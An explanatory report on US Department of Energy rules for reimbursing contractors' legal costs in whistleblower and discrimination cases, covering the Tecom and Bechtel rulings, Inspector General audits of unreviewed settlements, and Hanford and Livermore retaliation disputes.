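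When a case settles or a higher tribunal reverses a ruling, the letter calls for officials to consider whether the contractor retaliated. It sets no such test for a contractor that simply wins, so The Hill's *Energy Department improves whistleblower protections* overstated the change when it reported that officials would now consider whether a company had retaliated "regardless of who wins in court or arbitration."

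| Stage | Ordinary claims | Section 4712 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Case pending | Contracting officer may pay provisionally after a written justification | Contracting officer generally withholds payment; exceptions need security or other assurance and a promise to repay with interest |
| Contractor wins | Reasonable costs allowable, with no percentage cap | Up to 80 percent of reasonable costs |
| Contractor loses | Statute bars later fees; contracting officer decides on earlier costs case by case | All costs unallowable if the agency head orders corrective action |
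| Adverse ruling reversed | Statutory bar lapses; contracting officer may still weigh the original finding | Contracting officer may allow up to 80 percent, and may still weigh the original finding |
| Parties settle | No payment if retaliation was more likely than not | Up to 80 percent, and only if the employee had "very little likelihood" of winning |

### The written decision and recovery

The DEAR provision requires the contracting officer to consult the headquarters whistleblower contact before making the final decision on an ordinary claim. According to DOE's 2014 guidance, the purpose is to treat contractors evenhandedly and avoid unwarranted differences between sites. But that guidance also let contracting officers meet the requirement by consulting the lawyers at the site. Under the 2016 letter, those lawyers should consult headquarters in every case.

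The 2014 guidance describes a useful file for that consultation. The file would divide the costs into back pay, damages, the employee's legal fees and the contractor's own, and would note any admission of fault in the settlement and any similar complaints against the same manager. Headquarters lawyers are supposed to respond within 30 days. If the case settled, the contracting officer must put the decision in writing.

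A claim that passes the whistleblower test must still meet the contract's other conditions. For example, the standard litigation clause for large contracts other than management and operating contracts excludes liabilities that managers caused through willful misconduct or a failure of prudent business judgment. It also excludes punitive damages in nearly all cases. Contractors may insure against costs that DOE will not cover, but they must pay the premiums themselves.

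When DOE disallows costs it has already paid, it can ask for the money back or deduct it from later payments to the contractor. The contractor can challenge the contracting officer's final decision in the Court of Federal Claims, which considers the matter afresh. The employee, who may know most about what happened, is not a party to the case. Bechtel brought such a challenge over the Hanford costs. The rule DOE had applied to Bechtel came from a smaller dispute over Army housing.

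### *Geren v. Tecom*

Tecom, Inc. maintained military housing at Fort Hood, Texas, under a 1995 cost-reimbursement contract with the Army. A former employee sued the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, alleging sexual harassment and dismissal in retaliation for filing a harassment charge. Tecom spent $96,163.16 on its defense and settled for $50,000 without admitting wrongdoing. It asked the Army to reimburse the full $146,163.16, arguing that the allegations were false and that a trial would have cost about $300,000.

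The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals sided with Tecom in 2007, but the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Geren v. Tecom, Inc.* (2009).

The majority first concluded that if Tecom had lost at trial, neither the judgment nor its defense costs would have been allowable. Under the FAR, an allowable cost must comply with the contract's terms. Tecom's contract prohibited discrimination, so a verdict against Tecom would have established a breach. The court relied on *Dade Brothers*, a 1963 case in which a contractor violated a union agreement that its government contract required it to follow. That contractor could not charge the government for the resulting lawsuit, even though another clause covered litigation costs.

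The court then considered settlements. If settling made the costs allowable, a contractor certain to lose could recover everything by settling just before the verdict. To prevent this, the majority used a test from the FAR's rules on private fraud suits. The court had already extended that test to a shareholder suit against Boeing in 2002. Under this test, a contractor that settles can recover its defense and settlement costs only if it shows that the plaintiff had "very little likelihood of success on the merits."

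Judge Lourie dissented. He thought the test belonged in fraud cases, where the government is the alleged victim, and doubted that anyone could reliably predict the outcome of a lawsuit. People settle, he wrote, because neither side is sure of winning. His point about prediction is a good one and applies equally to the judgments DOE now asks of its contracting officers. But he did not adequately address the contractor that settles a case it knows it will lose.

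The court declined to rehear the case in October 2009. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) called the test "untenable." DOE did not issue formal instructions on the ruling until January 2014, according to *Allowability of Contractor Litigation Defense and Settlement Costs Under FAR 31.205-47* (Simmons, 2014). But it had already relied on the case before then, citing it in its October 2010 letter to Bechtel.

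### *Bechtel National v. United States*

Two former Hanford employees sued Bechtel in 2010 and 2012, alleging discrimination and retaliation. Both cases settled in 2012. Bechtel asked DOE to reimburse $250,000 in defense costs for each case but not the settlement payments, probably because its insurance covered them. DOE paid the $500,000 provisionally.

In May 2016, the contracting officer told Bechtel that he intended to disallow the money because each employee had more than a very little likelihood of winning. He made his decision final that September, about four years after the settlements, and said DOE would deduct the amount from future payments. *Appeals Court Rejects Bechtel Request for Legal Fees* (Barber, 2019) put the value of the treatment plant contract at $14.7 billion, so Bechtel was presumably fighting over the principle as much as the money.

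Bechtel had a stronger argument than Tecom did because its contract's litigation clause provided for reimbursement of liabilities to third parties, including the cost of lawsuits. Bechtel argued that this clause entitled it to reimbursement and that *Tecom* therefore did not apply. It lost in the Court of Federal Claims in 2018 and on appeal in the Federal Circuit's *Bechtel National, Inc. v. United States* (2019).

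The appeals court pointed out that the promise had exceptions, including one for costs that the contract's other provisions made unallowable. The ban on discrimination was such a provision. Bechtel also conceded that, on its own reading, DOE would have to pay even if an employee won a discrimination verdict. The court considered that result contrary to public policy.

Bechtel also argued that DOE had reimbursed contractors in discrimination cases before *Tecom*, which the government did not deny. The appeals court answered that past conduct helps interpret a contract only when the contract's language is ambiguous, and Bechtel's was not. The trial judge, Elaine Kaplan, had also reasoned that a court ruling had changed how the contract applied, though the contract itself had stayed the same.

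Bechtel's last main argument was that DOE had traditionally assumed nearly all the risk of its nuclear work, and that contractors might refuse to treat 56 million gallons of radioactive waste if that changed. The appeals court replied that this was a reason to amend the contract or the FAR. The argument has some force for accidents and contamination, which no private company could easily insure against. It is much weaker for the treatment of employees, which a company largely controls and which carries much the same legal risk at a bank or a supermarket.

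Bechtel had told the contracting officer that the employees' claims were weak, but it dropped that argument in court. As a result, neither court examined how a contracting officer should measure "very little likelihood."

### From discrimination suits to whistleblower claims

Both cases involved discrimination and retaliation for complaining about it. It remains unsettled whether *Tecom* also covers an employee like Keller, who reported a safety problem.

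Under the broad reading of the appeals court's reasoning, if breaching a contract makes the resulting legal costs unallowable, then retaliating against a whistleblower should too when the contract forbids it, as contracts with the Section 4712 clause do. On this view, the "more likely than not" test for ordinary claims may be too generous, and DOE should apply the stricter "very little likelihood" test to them as well.

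Judge Kaplan read *Tecom* more narrowly. She thought it rested on the especially strong public policy against discrimination and did not reach every breach of contract. Bechtel's contract also required it to work safely and obey all applicable laws. If any breach were enough to bar reimbursement, she reasoned, DOE could refuse to pay for almost any lawsuit, including one over an ordinary workplace injury, and the litigation clause would lose most of its purpose. The government's lawyer told her DOE had used *Tecom* only against breaches of anti-discrimination clauses. She admitted that her reading was hard to reconcile with some of the appeals court's language. The appeals court upheld her result and declined to decide how far *Tecom* extends.

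The *Tecom* test applies only where neither the contract nor the regulations specify how to treat a cost. For ordinary whistleblower claims, DOE has a specific provision that calls for a case-by-case decision, so a contractor could reasonably argue that *Tecom* does not apply. DOE could reply that the same provision requires the contracting officer to consider the contract's terms, including any ban on retaliation. In the 2016 letter, DOE used the "very little likelihood" test only for Section 4712 claims, where the FAR already required it.

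The narrow reading seems the safer prediction for now, because DOE's instructions follow it. But Judge Kaplan's distinction is not entirely persuasive. Congress has also prohibited retaliation against nuclear whistleblowers and specifically limited the use of public money to defend such cases, so it is hard to see why paying for only one kind of unlawful dismissal would offend public policy.

### How the rules developed

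The two tests have different origins. DOE's rule for ordinary claims grew out of its tradition of covering contractors' risks. DOE first set terms for contractors' legal spending in a 1994 interim policy. In 1997, it adopted the prudent business judgment standard for lawsuits by third parties, using a sexual harassment suit as its example. It described employee discrimination complaints as "normal business risks" and said it was not trying to shift all of that risk to contractors.

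DOE addressed the cost of whistleblower cases in a rule published on October 18, 2000, and explained the rule to contracting officers in a May 2001 letter. Congress added the bar on later fees in 2005. The 2014 guidance replaced the 2001 letter, and the August 2016 letter gave contracting officers a test for settlements.

The Section 4712 test came from fraud law. In 1996, regulators added the "very little likelihood" provision to the FAR for private suits under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue on the government's behalf. After Congress created the Section 4712 pilot, an interim rule in September 2013 disallowed the costs of any whistleblower case that the contractor settled. The final rule in July 2014 relaxed this by extending the fraud test to these settlements, according to the law firm McCarter & English. In 2023, regulators updated the FAR to reflect the permanent law,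 and its current provision on legal costs cites Section 4712 with no expiry date.

### Which text applies in December 2026

DOE revised the whole DEAR in November 2024. The section that extends the whistleblower provision to management and operating contracts is now numbered 970.3102-547 instead of 970.3102-05-47. That section, also titled *Costs related to legal and other proceedings*, requires the provision in the contractor's cost-reimbursement subcontracts too.

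A second change followed from the Trump administration's rewrite of the FAR. On June 24, 2026, DOE issued a class deviation, which lets contracting officers across the department depart from the published regulation. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-56 Class Deviation to DEAR Part 931* (2026) describes the deviation as a way to match the rewritten FAR and put DOE's rules into plain language. The new wording, in the Department of Energy's *Part 931* (2026), keeps provisional payment, separate accounting, the headquarters consultation and the case-by-case decision.

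DOE also published a marked-up version of *Part 931*, which shows two changes that may matter. Court actions now count if someone files them on the employee's behalf, and the definition of settlement and award costs now includes "back pay" instead of "underpayment for work performed." The new definition appears broader, because a dismissed employee's lost wages are mostly for work she was not allowed to do. But it does not make those wages allowable, and when the court decided *Tecom*, the FAR generally disallowed back pay except for work the employee had actually done.

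DOE and NNSA have also adopted the rewritten FAR provisions on costs. The new text, on the government's *FAR Overhaul* page, keeps both the "very little likelihood" test and the 80 percent limit. Under the codified FAR, if the costs of one proceeding are unallowable because of how it settled, the costs of a related proceeding over the same misconduct can become unallowable too. The rewritten text no longer extends this rule to settlements, which could help contractors.

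The formal rulemaking for the rewrite is not yet complete. The first four proposed rules, with comments due on July 23, 2026, included the FAR's part on ethics and whistleblowers but not its part on costs (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). The White House budget office, OMB (2026), said that two more packages would cover the remaining parts. The 2016 letter remains in effect until DOE replaces or cancels it, which the June 2026 text does not do.

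A contractor's terms also depend on when it signed. Bechtel's contract covered costs under the FAR as it stood on the contract date, so the courts applied the 2000 version almost two decades later. When DOE revised Part 719 in 2013, it had to add the changes to existing contracts through modifications that both sides signed. New wording can sometimes apply to older contracts, as in *Tecom*, where the court applied a 1996 FAR provision to a 1995 contract because it considered the provision a clarification of the existing rules. Keller's lawyer would need the company's contract and all its modifications to know which rules govern the bills in her case.

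## Settlement reviews, audits and recovery of money already paid

DOE's cost rules save money only when officials apply them to particular cases, which they can do at several points. A DOE lawyer reads law firms' invoices and approves larger settlements. The contracting officer decides whether the costs are allowable, and auditors can still question them years later. The Inspector General audited these checks in 2009 and 2016, and both times found that DOE had paid for settlements without any record that an official had looked into what caused them.

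### Who checks a settlement

The first reviewer is the site counsel, a DOE lawyer who represents the contracting officer on legal matters and usually works at the site's field office. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contractor Legal Management Requirements* (2013), the current text of Part 719, requires a contractor to notify the site counsel and the contracting officer in writing as soon as someone brings a legal proceeding against it. If DOE may end up paying, it can take over the defense or settle the case itself. Outside law firms must itemize their bills and certify them "under penalty of law," and the site counsel reports the costs to the General Counsel's office every quarter.

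The contractor also needs site counsel's permission for any settlement that requires it to pay $25,000 or more. If Ruth Keller's company wants to settle for $150,000, it must send site counsel a written statement that describes her allegations, the events behind them, the negotiations so far and the proposed terms, and explains why settling is in DOE's best interest. Once both sides sign, the company has seven days to hand over a copy of the agreement. It would not need permission to pay $24,000, but the contracting officer would still have to decide whether DOE should bear the cost.

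Site counsel's approval of a settlement does not commit the department to reimbursing it, so the company could still have to pay Keller out of its own money.

The two officials answer different questions, and their answers can conflict. If Keller has a strong case, paying her $150,000 is probably a good deal for DOE, which might otherwise fund a long defense. But a strong case also makes it more likely that the company retaliated, in which case the company should bear the cost. A contractor that explains to site counsel why it ought to settle may therefore be supplying evidence against its own request for reimbursement, though that evidence matters only if someone at DOE later decides whether the company should bear the cost.

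If Part 719 lapsed under the proposal pending since May 2026, the cost rules in the FAR and the DEAR would remain in force, but contractors would no longer have to ask DOE before settling unless their contracts required it. DOE committed to inviting public comment before letting any rule expire.

### The 2009 audit

The DOE Office of Inspector General first reported on missing settlement reviews in September 2009, four months after the *Tecom* ruling. Its report, *The Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties and Legal Costs* (2009), covered four unnamed contractors that together had spent more than $105 million on settlements and outside lawyers in the five years to March 2008.

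Two of the contractors had settled five cases without DOE analyzing whether misconduct by senior managers had caused the liability. Four came from one site, where a series of employees had alleged retaliation by management, including for protected disclosures. The fifth, which cost well over $1 million, involved allegations of fraud and breach of contract.

DOE's lawyers had never received another nine settlements, worth more than $460,000. The contractor described them as severance payments and other personnel matters, but the auditors noted that it had booked them as legal costs and that its own lawyer had written that one was a settlement, not a layoff. DOE and the contractor had still not agreed on a legal management plan, which Part 719 had required since 2001 and which could have specified which settlements needed approval.

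By contrast, DOE examined the facts of a wrongful termination case in which a jury had found that the contractor acted fraudulently, willfully and recklessly. DOE concluded that about 90 percent of the multimillion-dollar settlement was punitive and therefore unallowable.

The auditors also found weak checks on invoices. One contractor had reimbursed consultants for three first-class round trips, and another had paid a lawyer his full rate for 14 driving trips. DOE was supposed to review a sample of bills every year at one site, but it had done so only once since 2001 and never finalized the report. The site counsel's post had been vacant for two years. This small example shows how much a check can depend on one person, which matters more after DOE's staff losses in 2025.

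DOE's General Counsel's office objected that the auditors had identified only about $300,000 in questionable costs out of $105 million, or 0.3 percent, and that going back over every invoice might cost more than it recovered. The cost concern is reasonable, and the auditors narrowed their recommendation to high-value invoices. The percentage is less persuasive because the $300,000 consisted of lawyers' fees connected with environmental fines at two contractors and did not include the settlements, whose allowability nobody had assessed.

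The office also argued that no rule required a separate decision on whether each settlement was allowable, and that the exclusion for misconduct covered only the few senior managers identified in a contract. The auditors agreed that most cases would not need such a decision, but all five cases they had singled out included allegations against managers of that rank.

### The 2016 audit and its $62 million

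The DOE Office of Inspector General began a follow-up audit in December 2013 and reported in February 2016, five months before GAO published its findings on whistleblowers. The *Followup Audit of the Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines* (2016) found that DOE had fixed some of the earlier problems. Contractors had legal management plans, and DOE had stopped paying legal costs connected with fines. From fiscal 2009 to 2013, DOE reimbursed contractors for more than $84 million in legal costs.

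The auditors examined all 46 settlements at six contractors and found no documented settlement review for 36 of them, or 78 percent. DOE had reimbursed more than $62 million for those 36 cases, including settlement and legal costs.

| Type of case | Settlements with no documented review | Costs DOE reimbursed | Did DOE require a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 7 | Over $1.1 million | Yes, in written guidance from January 2014 |
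| Whistleblower | 3 | Over $1.8 million | Yes |
| Other, including intellectual property, union grievances and contract law | 26 | Almost $59 million | No |

Whistleblower cases accounted for about 3 percent of the $62 million, though critics have often read the whole sum as money spent on fighting whistleblowers. At least $39 million went to the settlements themselves and not to lawyers, but *Why is DOE Still Funding Fights against Whistleblowers?*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight about contractors that had broken the law, called the total "$62 million in legal fees". DOE had no requirement to review 26 of the 36 settlements behind the 78 percent figure, although the auditors thought it should have had one. The other ten lacked a review that DOE's own policy called for.

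The whistleblower figure is still large for three cases, averaging more than $600,000 each. In one of them, an employee had won a judgment and damages for retaliation, and a DOE site later turned the same person down for a job, partly because of the retaliation complaint. The auditors did not specify which of the two disputes the settlement resolved, but they found no evidence that a contracting officer had decided whether DOE should pay.

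Two of the cases had settled in 2010, so by February 2016 the six-year limit on recovering the money probably had little more than a year left.

Some of the discrimination cases also contained signs of wrongdoing. One contractor reprimanded an employee in writing for his behavior toward the person who complained, and another demoted an employee partly for the same reason. In a third case, an investigation found probable cause for the claim. Under *Tecom*, DOE should have paid for these cases only if the claims had very little likelihood of success, which looks hard to show after a reprimand or a finding of probable cause.

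### The ten settlements that DOE reviewed

DOE documented reviews of the other ten settlements and avoided more than $1 million in costs as a result. Five of the reviews took place after the parties had settled, and these produced $278,000 of the savings. One field office carried out all ten. An official at one site told the auditors that his office had developed its own process for discrimination cases, so most of the reviews may have involved such cases.

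The result shows that reviews can pay for themselves, but it is weak evidence of how much DOE lost on the 36 cases it did not review. The auditors did not report the total cost of the ten reviewed cases, so we don't know what share DOE refused to pay. Employment cases also differ from patent disputes, where there may be no misconduct to find. Similar savings seem most plausible for the ten unreviewed discrimination and whistleblower cases, which cost a total of about $3 million.

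The six contractors came from two sites that the auditors chose by judgment rather than at random, so the results cannot be generalized to the rest of DOE. The results also date from a period when DOE's policy on discrimination settlements was unsettled.

The auditors identified that uncertainty as the first cause. The General Counsel's office began considering guidance on *Tecom* as early as 2010, but contractors that ran sites under management and operating contracts argued that the ruling did not apply to them. The office concluded in February 2012 that it did, and issued guidance in January 2014. It admitted that the guidance had taken too long, and some contractors still disagreed. The auditors also blamed DOE for not ensuring that field offices followed its existing policy on whistleblower cases, and for having no guidance on when to review other settlements or when to review a settlement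 again after the parties had signed.

The delay explains the discrimination cases better than the whistleblower cases, because DOE already had a rule from 2000 that required a case-by-case decision on whistleblower costs.

### Whether a second review is needed

DOE's lawyers replied to the auditors that site counsel and the contracting officer discuss a settlement before the contractor signs it, so that the contractor knows what DOE will reimburse. They said that reviewing the same costs again afterwards would be "duplicative."

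If that was how officials worked, some of the 36 settlements may have had a real review that nobody wrote down. The auditors accepted that one review is enough when officials know all the facts in advance. But they found that contracting officers had frequently told contractors that permission to settle did not determine whether the costs were allowable, so in those cases a later review would not have repeated an earlier decision. DOE had also found new facts in the reviews it did carry out.

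The auditors have the stronger argument. A review before the settlement is cheaper and gives the contractor some certainty, but it counts only if the contracting officer decides who should pay and records the reasons. Without a record, neither an auditor nor a later contracting officer can tell whether the approval was deliberate or an oversight.

DOE agreed to all three recommendations, which were to develop procedures for reviewing settlements other than the whistleblower cases covered by the August 2016 acquisition letter, to develop procedures for reviews after a settlement, and to document decisions on allowability. The recommendations did not include going back over the 36 settlements. According to POGO, Senator Markey wrote to the Secretary of Energy to ask how DOE planned to review them and recover any money it should not have paid.

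### The documents in the Busche inquiry

A reviewer also needs evidence, and the contractor holds most of it. In 2014 the Inspector General could not get it in a prominent Hanford case. URS Energy and Construction, Bechtel's main subcontractor on the waste treatment plant, dismissed Donna Busche on February 18. Busche, who checked the plant's compliance with permits and safety documents, said the company had punished her for raising safety concerns. On March 6, the Secretary of Energy's office asked the Inspector General to investigate.

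By April 9, investigators examining Donna Busche's termination had interviewed only three of the 23 people they had asked to see, according to a Greenwire story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2014). Bechtel then withheld 235 documents and URS withheld 4,305, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014). In October the Inspector General ended the inquiry without offering an opinion on why Busche had lost her job.

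The companies' main argument was privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers and lawyers' preparations for a case. They expected Busche to sue and feared that showing the documents to the Inspector General would allow her to demand them too. Their contracts required them to produce even privileged documents for government audit, but their lawyers argued that these clauses were too broad to enforce when litigation was likely. URS also withheld 2,754 documents that it classed as irrelevant to the inquiry, without claiming privilege over them, and eventually agreed to release only some of them.

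Bechtel disputed the account, saying that it had offered a way to share protected documents without losing the protection and that the Inspector General had declined, according to Nextgov's *Hanford Waste Contractors Refuse to Cooperate with IG*. It also pointed out that URS had decided to dismiss Busche. URS said her claim had no merit. DOE said it had promptly handed over everything it had, according to Northwest News Network's *Hanford Whistleblower Investigation Folds With Few Available Documents* (2014). Senator McCaskill asked DOE whether it could withhold the companies' fees or recover the cost of the inquiry.

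The fear of losing privilege had some basis. Legal papers that contractors share with DOE stay protected only as long as the two have a common interest in the case, and a contractor under investigation by DOE's watchdog could reasonably doubt that a court would find one.

The Inspector General's 2014 inquiry examined why Busche was dismissed, and a contracting officer who reviews a settlement has to answer much the same question about the employee. The contracting officer has more leverage, because contractors must comply with Part 719 before DOE will reimburse any legal costs, and since August 2016 a contracting officer may refuse payment if a contractor's answers are late or incomplete. A contractor seeking reimbursement therefore has a reason to open its files. In the Busche inquiry, the Inspector General could only ask for information and, when the companies refused, report their refusal.

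### Audits after the money has gone

If site counsel and the contracting officer both let a cost through, the last routine check is an incurred-cost audit, in which auditors test what a contractor charged over a year or more. In 1994 the Inspector General had too few staff to finish these audits promptly, so it adopted an approach in which management and operating contractors' internal auditors examined their own employers' costs. The Inspector General then made a limited assessment of the results. So during the years covered by both reports on legal costs, contractors' own employees largely carried out the routine check on their legal spending.

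GAO had warned of conflicts of interest before DOE began relying on contractors' internal audits. Between 2017 and 2021, the Inspector General reviewed this arrangement nine times and concluded that the audits did not adequately evaluate costs. GAO had meanwhile found more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs that nobody had audited as required, some of them too old to recover. In 2021, the Inspector General set up a division to audit management and operating contracts independently. For most other cost-reimbursement contracts, including the larger cleanup contracts at Hanford, DOE's program offices buy audits from a private accounting firm or from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which mainly serves the Pentagon.

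The new division has struggled to get resources. The Inspector General estimated in 2021 that independent audits would cost $18.7 million a year and need the equivalent of 87 full-time staff. Its fiscal 2025 budget request put the estimate at $43.7 million. In July 2025, GAO criticized the 2021 figure as a rough guess based on limited data. The Inspector General had assumed that it would use only its own auditors and that the number of contracts would stay at 23, and had left out related work such as reviews of contractors' business systems. GAO recommended a full estimate of the long-term cost of each way of doing the audits, and the Inspector General agreed.

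By December 2024, outside auditors had completed 14 audits of 11 contracts for the Inspector General. The division's own staff, about 40 people in March 2024, had not completed any. The Inspector General had suggested that DOE might recover as much as $48.75 million a year once the program was fully running, but it extrapolated that figure from the Defense Contract Audit Agency's returns on its own audits. At the newer cost estimate, recoveries of that size would barely cover the cost of the program, although audits may also deter contractors from overcharging.

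Some audits are also issued very late. In March 2026 the Inspector General issued one on costs that the contractor Consolidated Nuclear Security claimed for fiscal 2016 to 2018. Because of a six-year limit, DOE may have run out of time to recover the oldest of those costs.

### What DOE does with questioned costs

Auditors can only question a cost, and DOE management then decides whether to disallow it. In the six months to March 31, 2026, management made decisions on $260,573,467 of questioned costs from seven reports and disallowed none of it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

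Part of the explanation is that about $97.6 million of the costs that auditors newly questioned in those months were fees that contractors had properly earned but entered in the wrong place in their accounts. For example, auditors questioned more than $63 million at Lawrence Livermore for this reason, although DOE had already determined that the contractor was entitled to the fee, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Costs Incurred and Claimed for Fiscal Year 2021* (2026). These fees probably account for nearly all of the $97.8 million that management cleared in the category of alleged violations, so DOE had little to recover in that category.

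Most of the rest, almost $160 million, consisted of costs that auditors had called unreasonable or unnecessary in reports from before October 2025. Management cleared the whole amount. That is harder to explain as bookkeeping, and it gives some support to the view that DOE rarely overrules its contractors on cost. But the figures cover costs of every kind over half a year, so they do not show how DOE treats legal bills. None of the reports the Inspector General issued in that period has a title about legal costs, and the 2016 audit appears to be the last on the subject.

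DOE does recover money when the facts are simple. After investigators found that a contractor employee at Hanford had recorded about 1,069 hours he did not work, DOE recovered the $83,416 it had paid for them. To recover legal costs, DOE must make a harder judgment about why a company dismissed someone, and it often has to resolve a dispute with the contractor. DOE did not finally win the Bechtel case until about seven years after the settlements.

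## Amounts paid in known cases

Little is public about what DOE has paid in particular retaliation cases. The Inspector General's 2016 audit gave only a combined figure for the three whistleblower settlements it covered. Most other figures come from members of Congress, who released them while at least some of the disputes were still open, so the sums below are running totals.

| Case | What DOE had repaid | Made public | State of the dispute then |
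|---|---|---|---|
| David Lappa, Livermore | Over $300,000 | 2000 | State lawsuit pending |
| Pipefitters, Hanford | Over $200,000 to over $500,000, depending on the speaker | 2000 | Second dispute pending in state court |
| Mark Graf, Rocky Flats (Colorado) | Over $200,000, which the contractor then returned | 2000 | DOE still deciding what was allowable |
| Joe Gutierrez, Los Alamos | No separate figure | 2000 | Contractor appealing a ruling for the employee |
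| Walter Tamosaitis and Donna Busche, Hanford | $3.5 million | 2014 | Both lawsuits pending |
| Six or eight lawsuits, Livermore | Over $24 million | 2018 | Several lawsuits pending |

### The "zero tolerance" hearing

By May 2000, three consecutive Secretaries of Energy had promised "zero tolerance" for reprisals. On May 23, a House subcommittee examined whether DOE was serious about that promise. The testimony is in the House Committee on Commerce's *Whistleblowers at Department of Energy Facilities* (2000).

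David Lappa had been a nuclear engineer at Lawrence Livermore for 20 years. In 1997 he sat on a committee investigating why workers had put too much plutonium into sealed workstations, which risked an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. He thought some of the violations might have been deliberate and refused to sign a report that left this out. According to his lawyers at the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, supervisors then took away his assignments and moved him into a windowless storage closet.

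Labor Department investigators found that the laboratory had retaliated, and they ordered the University of California, which ran it, to pay Lappa $32,500 for counseling and legal fees. The university did not appeal. Lappa said the harassment continued, sued in state court and resigned in February 2000. Representative Richard Burr, who chaired the hearing, said DOE had repaid the university more than $300,000 for fighting the complaint and the lawsuit.

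Tom Carpenter, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, argued that the payments should have stopped with the Labor Department's finding of retaliation, which became final when the university let it stand. Robert Van Ness, a university vice president, still denied any retaliation and said the university had accepted the finding to put the matter behind it. He also said contractors lost reimbursement only when a judge found retaliation after a hearing. If he described the contract correctly, the university was entitled to the money, but a contractor could also accept a finding of retaliation and still charge DOE for the legal costs of having contested it.

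The Hanford case began in May 1997, when a crew of seven pipefitters refused to use valves not rated for the pressure of a test on a radioactive waste line. Within days their employer, part of the Fluor group, told them it was laying them off. Labor Department investigators found that it had retaliated against five of the seven. Fluor appealed, then settled the day before the hearing in early 1998. It rehired the men and paid them $334,000 in total, according to Randall Walli, the crew's foreman.

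Fluor then sued the pipefitters, claiming that their union grievances breached the settlement. A federal court ruled against the company and made it pay the settlement with interest, plus the men's legal fees. Walli testified that DOE covered those costs too. This payment is the hardest in the case to justify because Fluor had lost, and under the contract clause that Carpenter quoted, costs associated with an employee's claim were generally unallowable after a ruling against the contractor unless it eventually won.

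Speakers at the hearing disagreed about the total. Burr said Fluor had spent more than $200,000 of public money fighting the pipefitters. Carpenter said DOE had reimbursed nearly $500,000 for the settlement and the failed lawsuit, and Representative Diana DeGette put the legal fees at over $500,000. Burr's figure plus the settlement is about $534,000, so DeGette may have counted the settlement as legal fees.

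Fluor laid most of the men off again after about six months. The investigators again found retaliation, and Fluor appealed again. According to Walli, the company refused both times to use a mediation board that DOE supported and that Fluor belonged to. Ten pipefitters were suing in state court by the time of the hearing.

DOE did not always know which legal costs it had reimbursed. On May 18, it told the subcommittee that it had not reimbursed the contractor Kaiser-Hill for legal fees in the case of Mark Graf, a whistleblower at the Rocky Flats plant. On May 22, the day before the hearing, it reported that it had. The reimbursement was more than $200,000.

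Mary Anne Sullivan, DOE's General Counsel, said the department's lawyer at the site had told Kaiser-Hill not to reimburse its subcontractor's defense costs until the case was over. Kaiser-Hill had instead included them in a larger bill that did not identify them as legal costs. The company wrote DOE a check when its managers discovered the mistake. Sullivan said DOE would have caught the payment in its final review. It might have, but at the time DOE's lawyers did not review subcontractors' legal bills as they did the main contractors'.

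No one could say how much DOE had paid in Joe Gutierrez's case. Gutierrez, who assessed operations at Los Alamos, disclosed in 1996 that the laboratory was not complying with the Clean Air Act, although it claimed to be. He received a poor appraisal the next year and filed a complaint. A Labor Department judge ruled for him in January 1999 after a five-day hearing, and the university appealed. Van Ness said Gutierrez's job as an internal auditor required him to go to his managers before the press.

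Gutierrez had asked only that the university delete a sentence or two from his appraisal. By May 2000 he had spent about $50,000 of his own money. The university used its own lawyers, whose salaries DOE paid as overhead, so it sent no separate bill for the case. Burr said he understood that contractors had to track such costs separately. Without separate tracking, a contractor with a large legal department could fight a claim for years, and Congress would have no cost figure to question.

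### How DOE and its critics argued the point

Sullivan argued that DOE had done more than other agencies. It had created its own hearing process before Congress protected most of its contractors' employees, and she believed no other agency had a policy of refusing to pay any of its contractors' whistleblower defense costs. She also argued that some claims were false, saying that during layoffs, employees who feared for their jobs had tried to present themselves as whistleblowers.

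Her evidence was weak. She said that 42 percent of the concerns DOE's employee concerns offices pursued in 1998 were unsubstantiated. Representative Ted Strickland replied that the other 58 percent must then have had some substance. Sullivan explained that these were workplace concerns, not retaliation cases, so the figures were of little use to the subcommittee in judging retaliation claims. Van Ness gave more relevant figures. Six of Livermore's roughly 8,000 employees had claimed retaliation in ten years, and four of those cases ended in a finding of no retaliation, though those findings came partly from the university's own process.

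The critics said DOE's payments prolonged the disputes. Carpenter argued that a contractor paying its own lawyers would consider whether a case was worth fighting, while one with federal money could keep an employee out of work for years and settle just before a ruling that would cut off its funds. He wanted DOE to pay only when one of its officials had ordered, in writing, the conduct the employee complained about. The pipefitters' settlement just before the hearing fits his account, though companies that pay their own lawyers also settle at the last minute.

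Sullivan conceded part of this, writing that reimbursement "provides little incentive for the early resolution of employee complaints." DOE had drafted a clause to end payment after an adverse determination, but some commenters objected that it would push contractors to settle weak claims, and DOE then proposed giving contracting officers more discretion. The terms varied from site to site, and negotiators at Rocky Flats had nearly completed a new contract with no such limit before Sullivan intervened. The rule DOE published that October gave contracting officers more discretion, and DOE still uses this approach for ordinary claims.

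Van Ness also argued that reimbursement did not disadvantage employees, because they could find lawyers who would work for a share of any award. Gutierrez told DeGette that his own lawyer was not doing so. Carpenter testified that commercial firms saw little profit in such cases. Even his nonprofit's clients had to cover expenses, including transcripts that often cost $2 a page.

After Representative Ed Bryant asked for examples of DOE refusing to pay, DOE submitted a list of ten cases in which it had denied or provisionally denied a contractor's legal costs. Seven involved fraud suits filed on the government's behalf, in which contracting officers were already generally supposed to withhold payment under DOE's rules. The other three concerned toxic exposure, age discrimination and severance pay. DOE did not describe any of the ten as a retaliation claim, the kind of case the subcommittee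 was investigating. However, David Carbaugh, who had brought one of the fraud suits, said he had lost his job as a Hanford accountant for reporting inflated costs.

### Tamosaitis and Busche at the Hanford treatment plant

The largest sum tied to named whistleblowers comes from Bechtel's waste treatment plant project at Hanford. Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology there for the subcontractor URS until July 2010, when he lost the post shortly after raising concerns about whether the plant would operate safely and efficiently. URS kept him on staff but, according to his lawyer, gave him no meaningful work for 15 months. It laid him off in 2013. URS dismissed Donna Busche in February 2014. She had warned that the designers had neglected basic nuclear safety from the start of construction.

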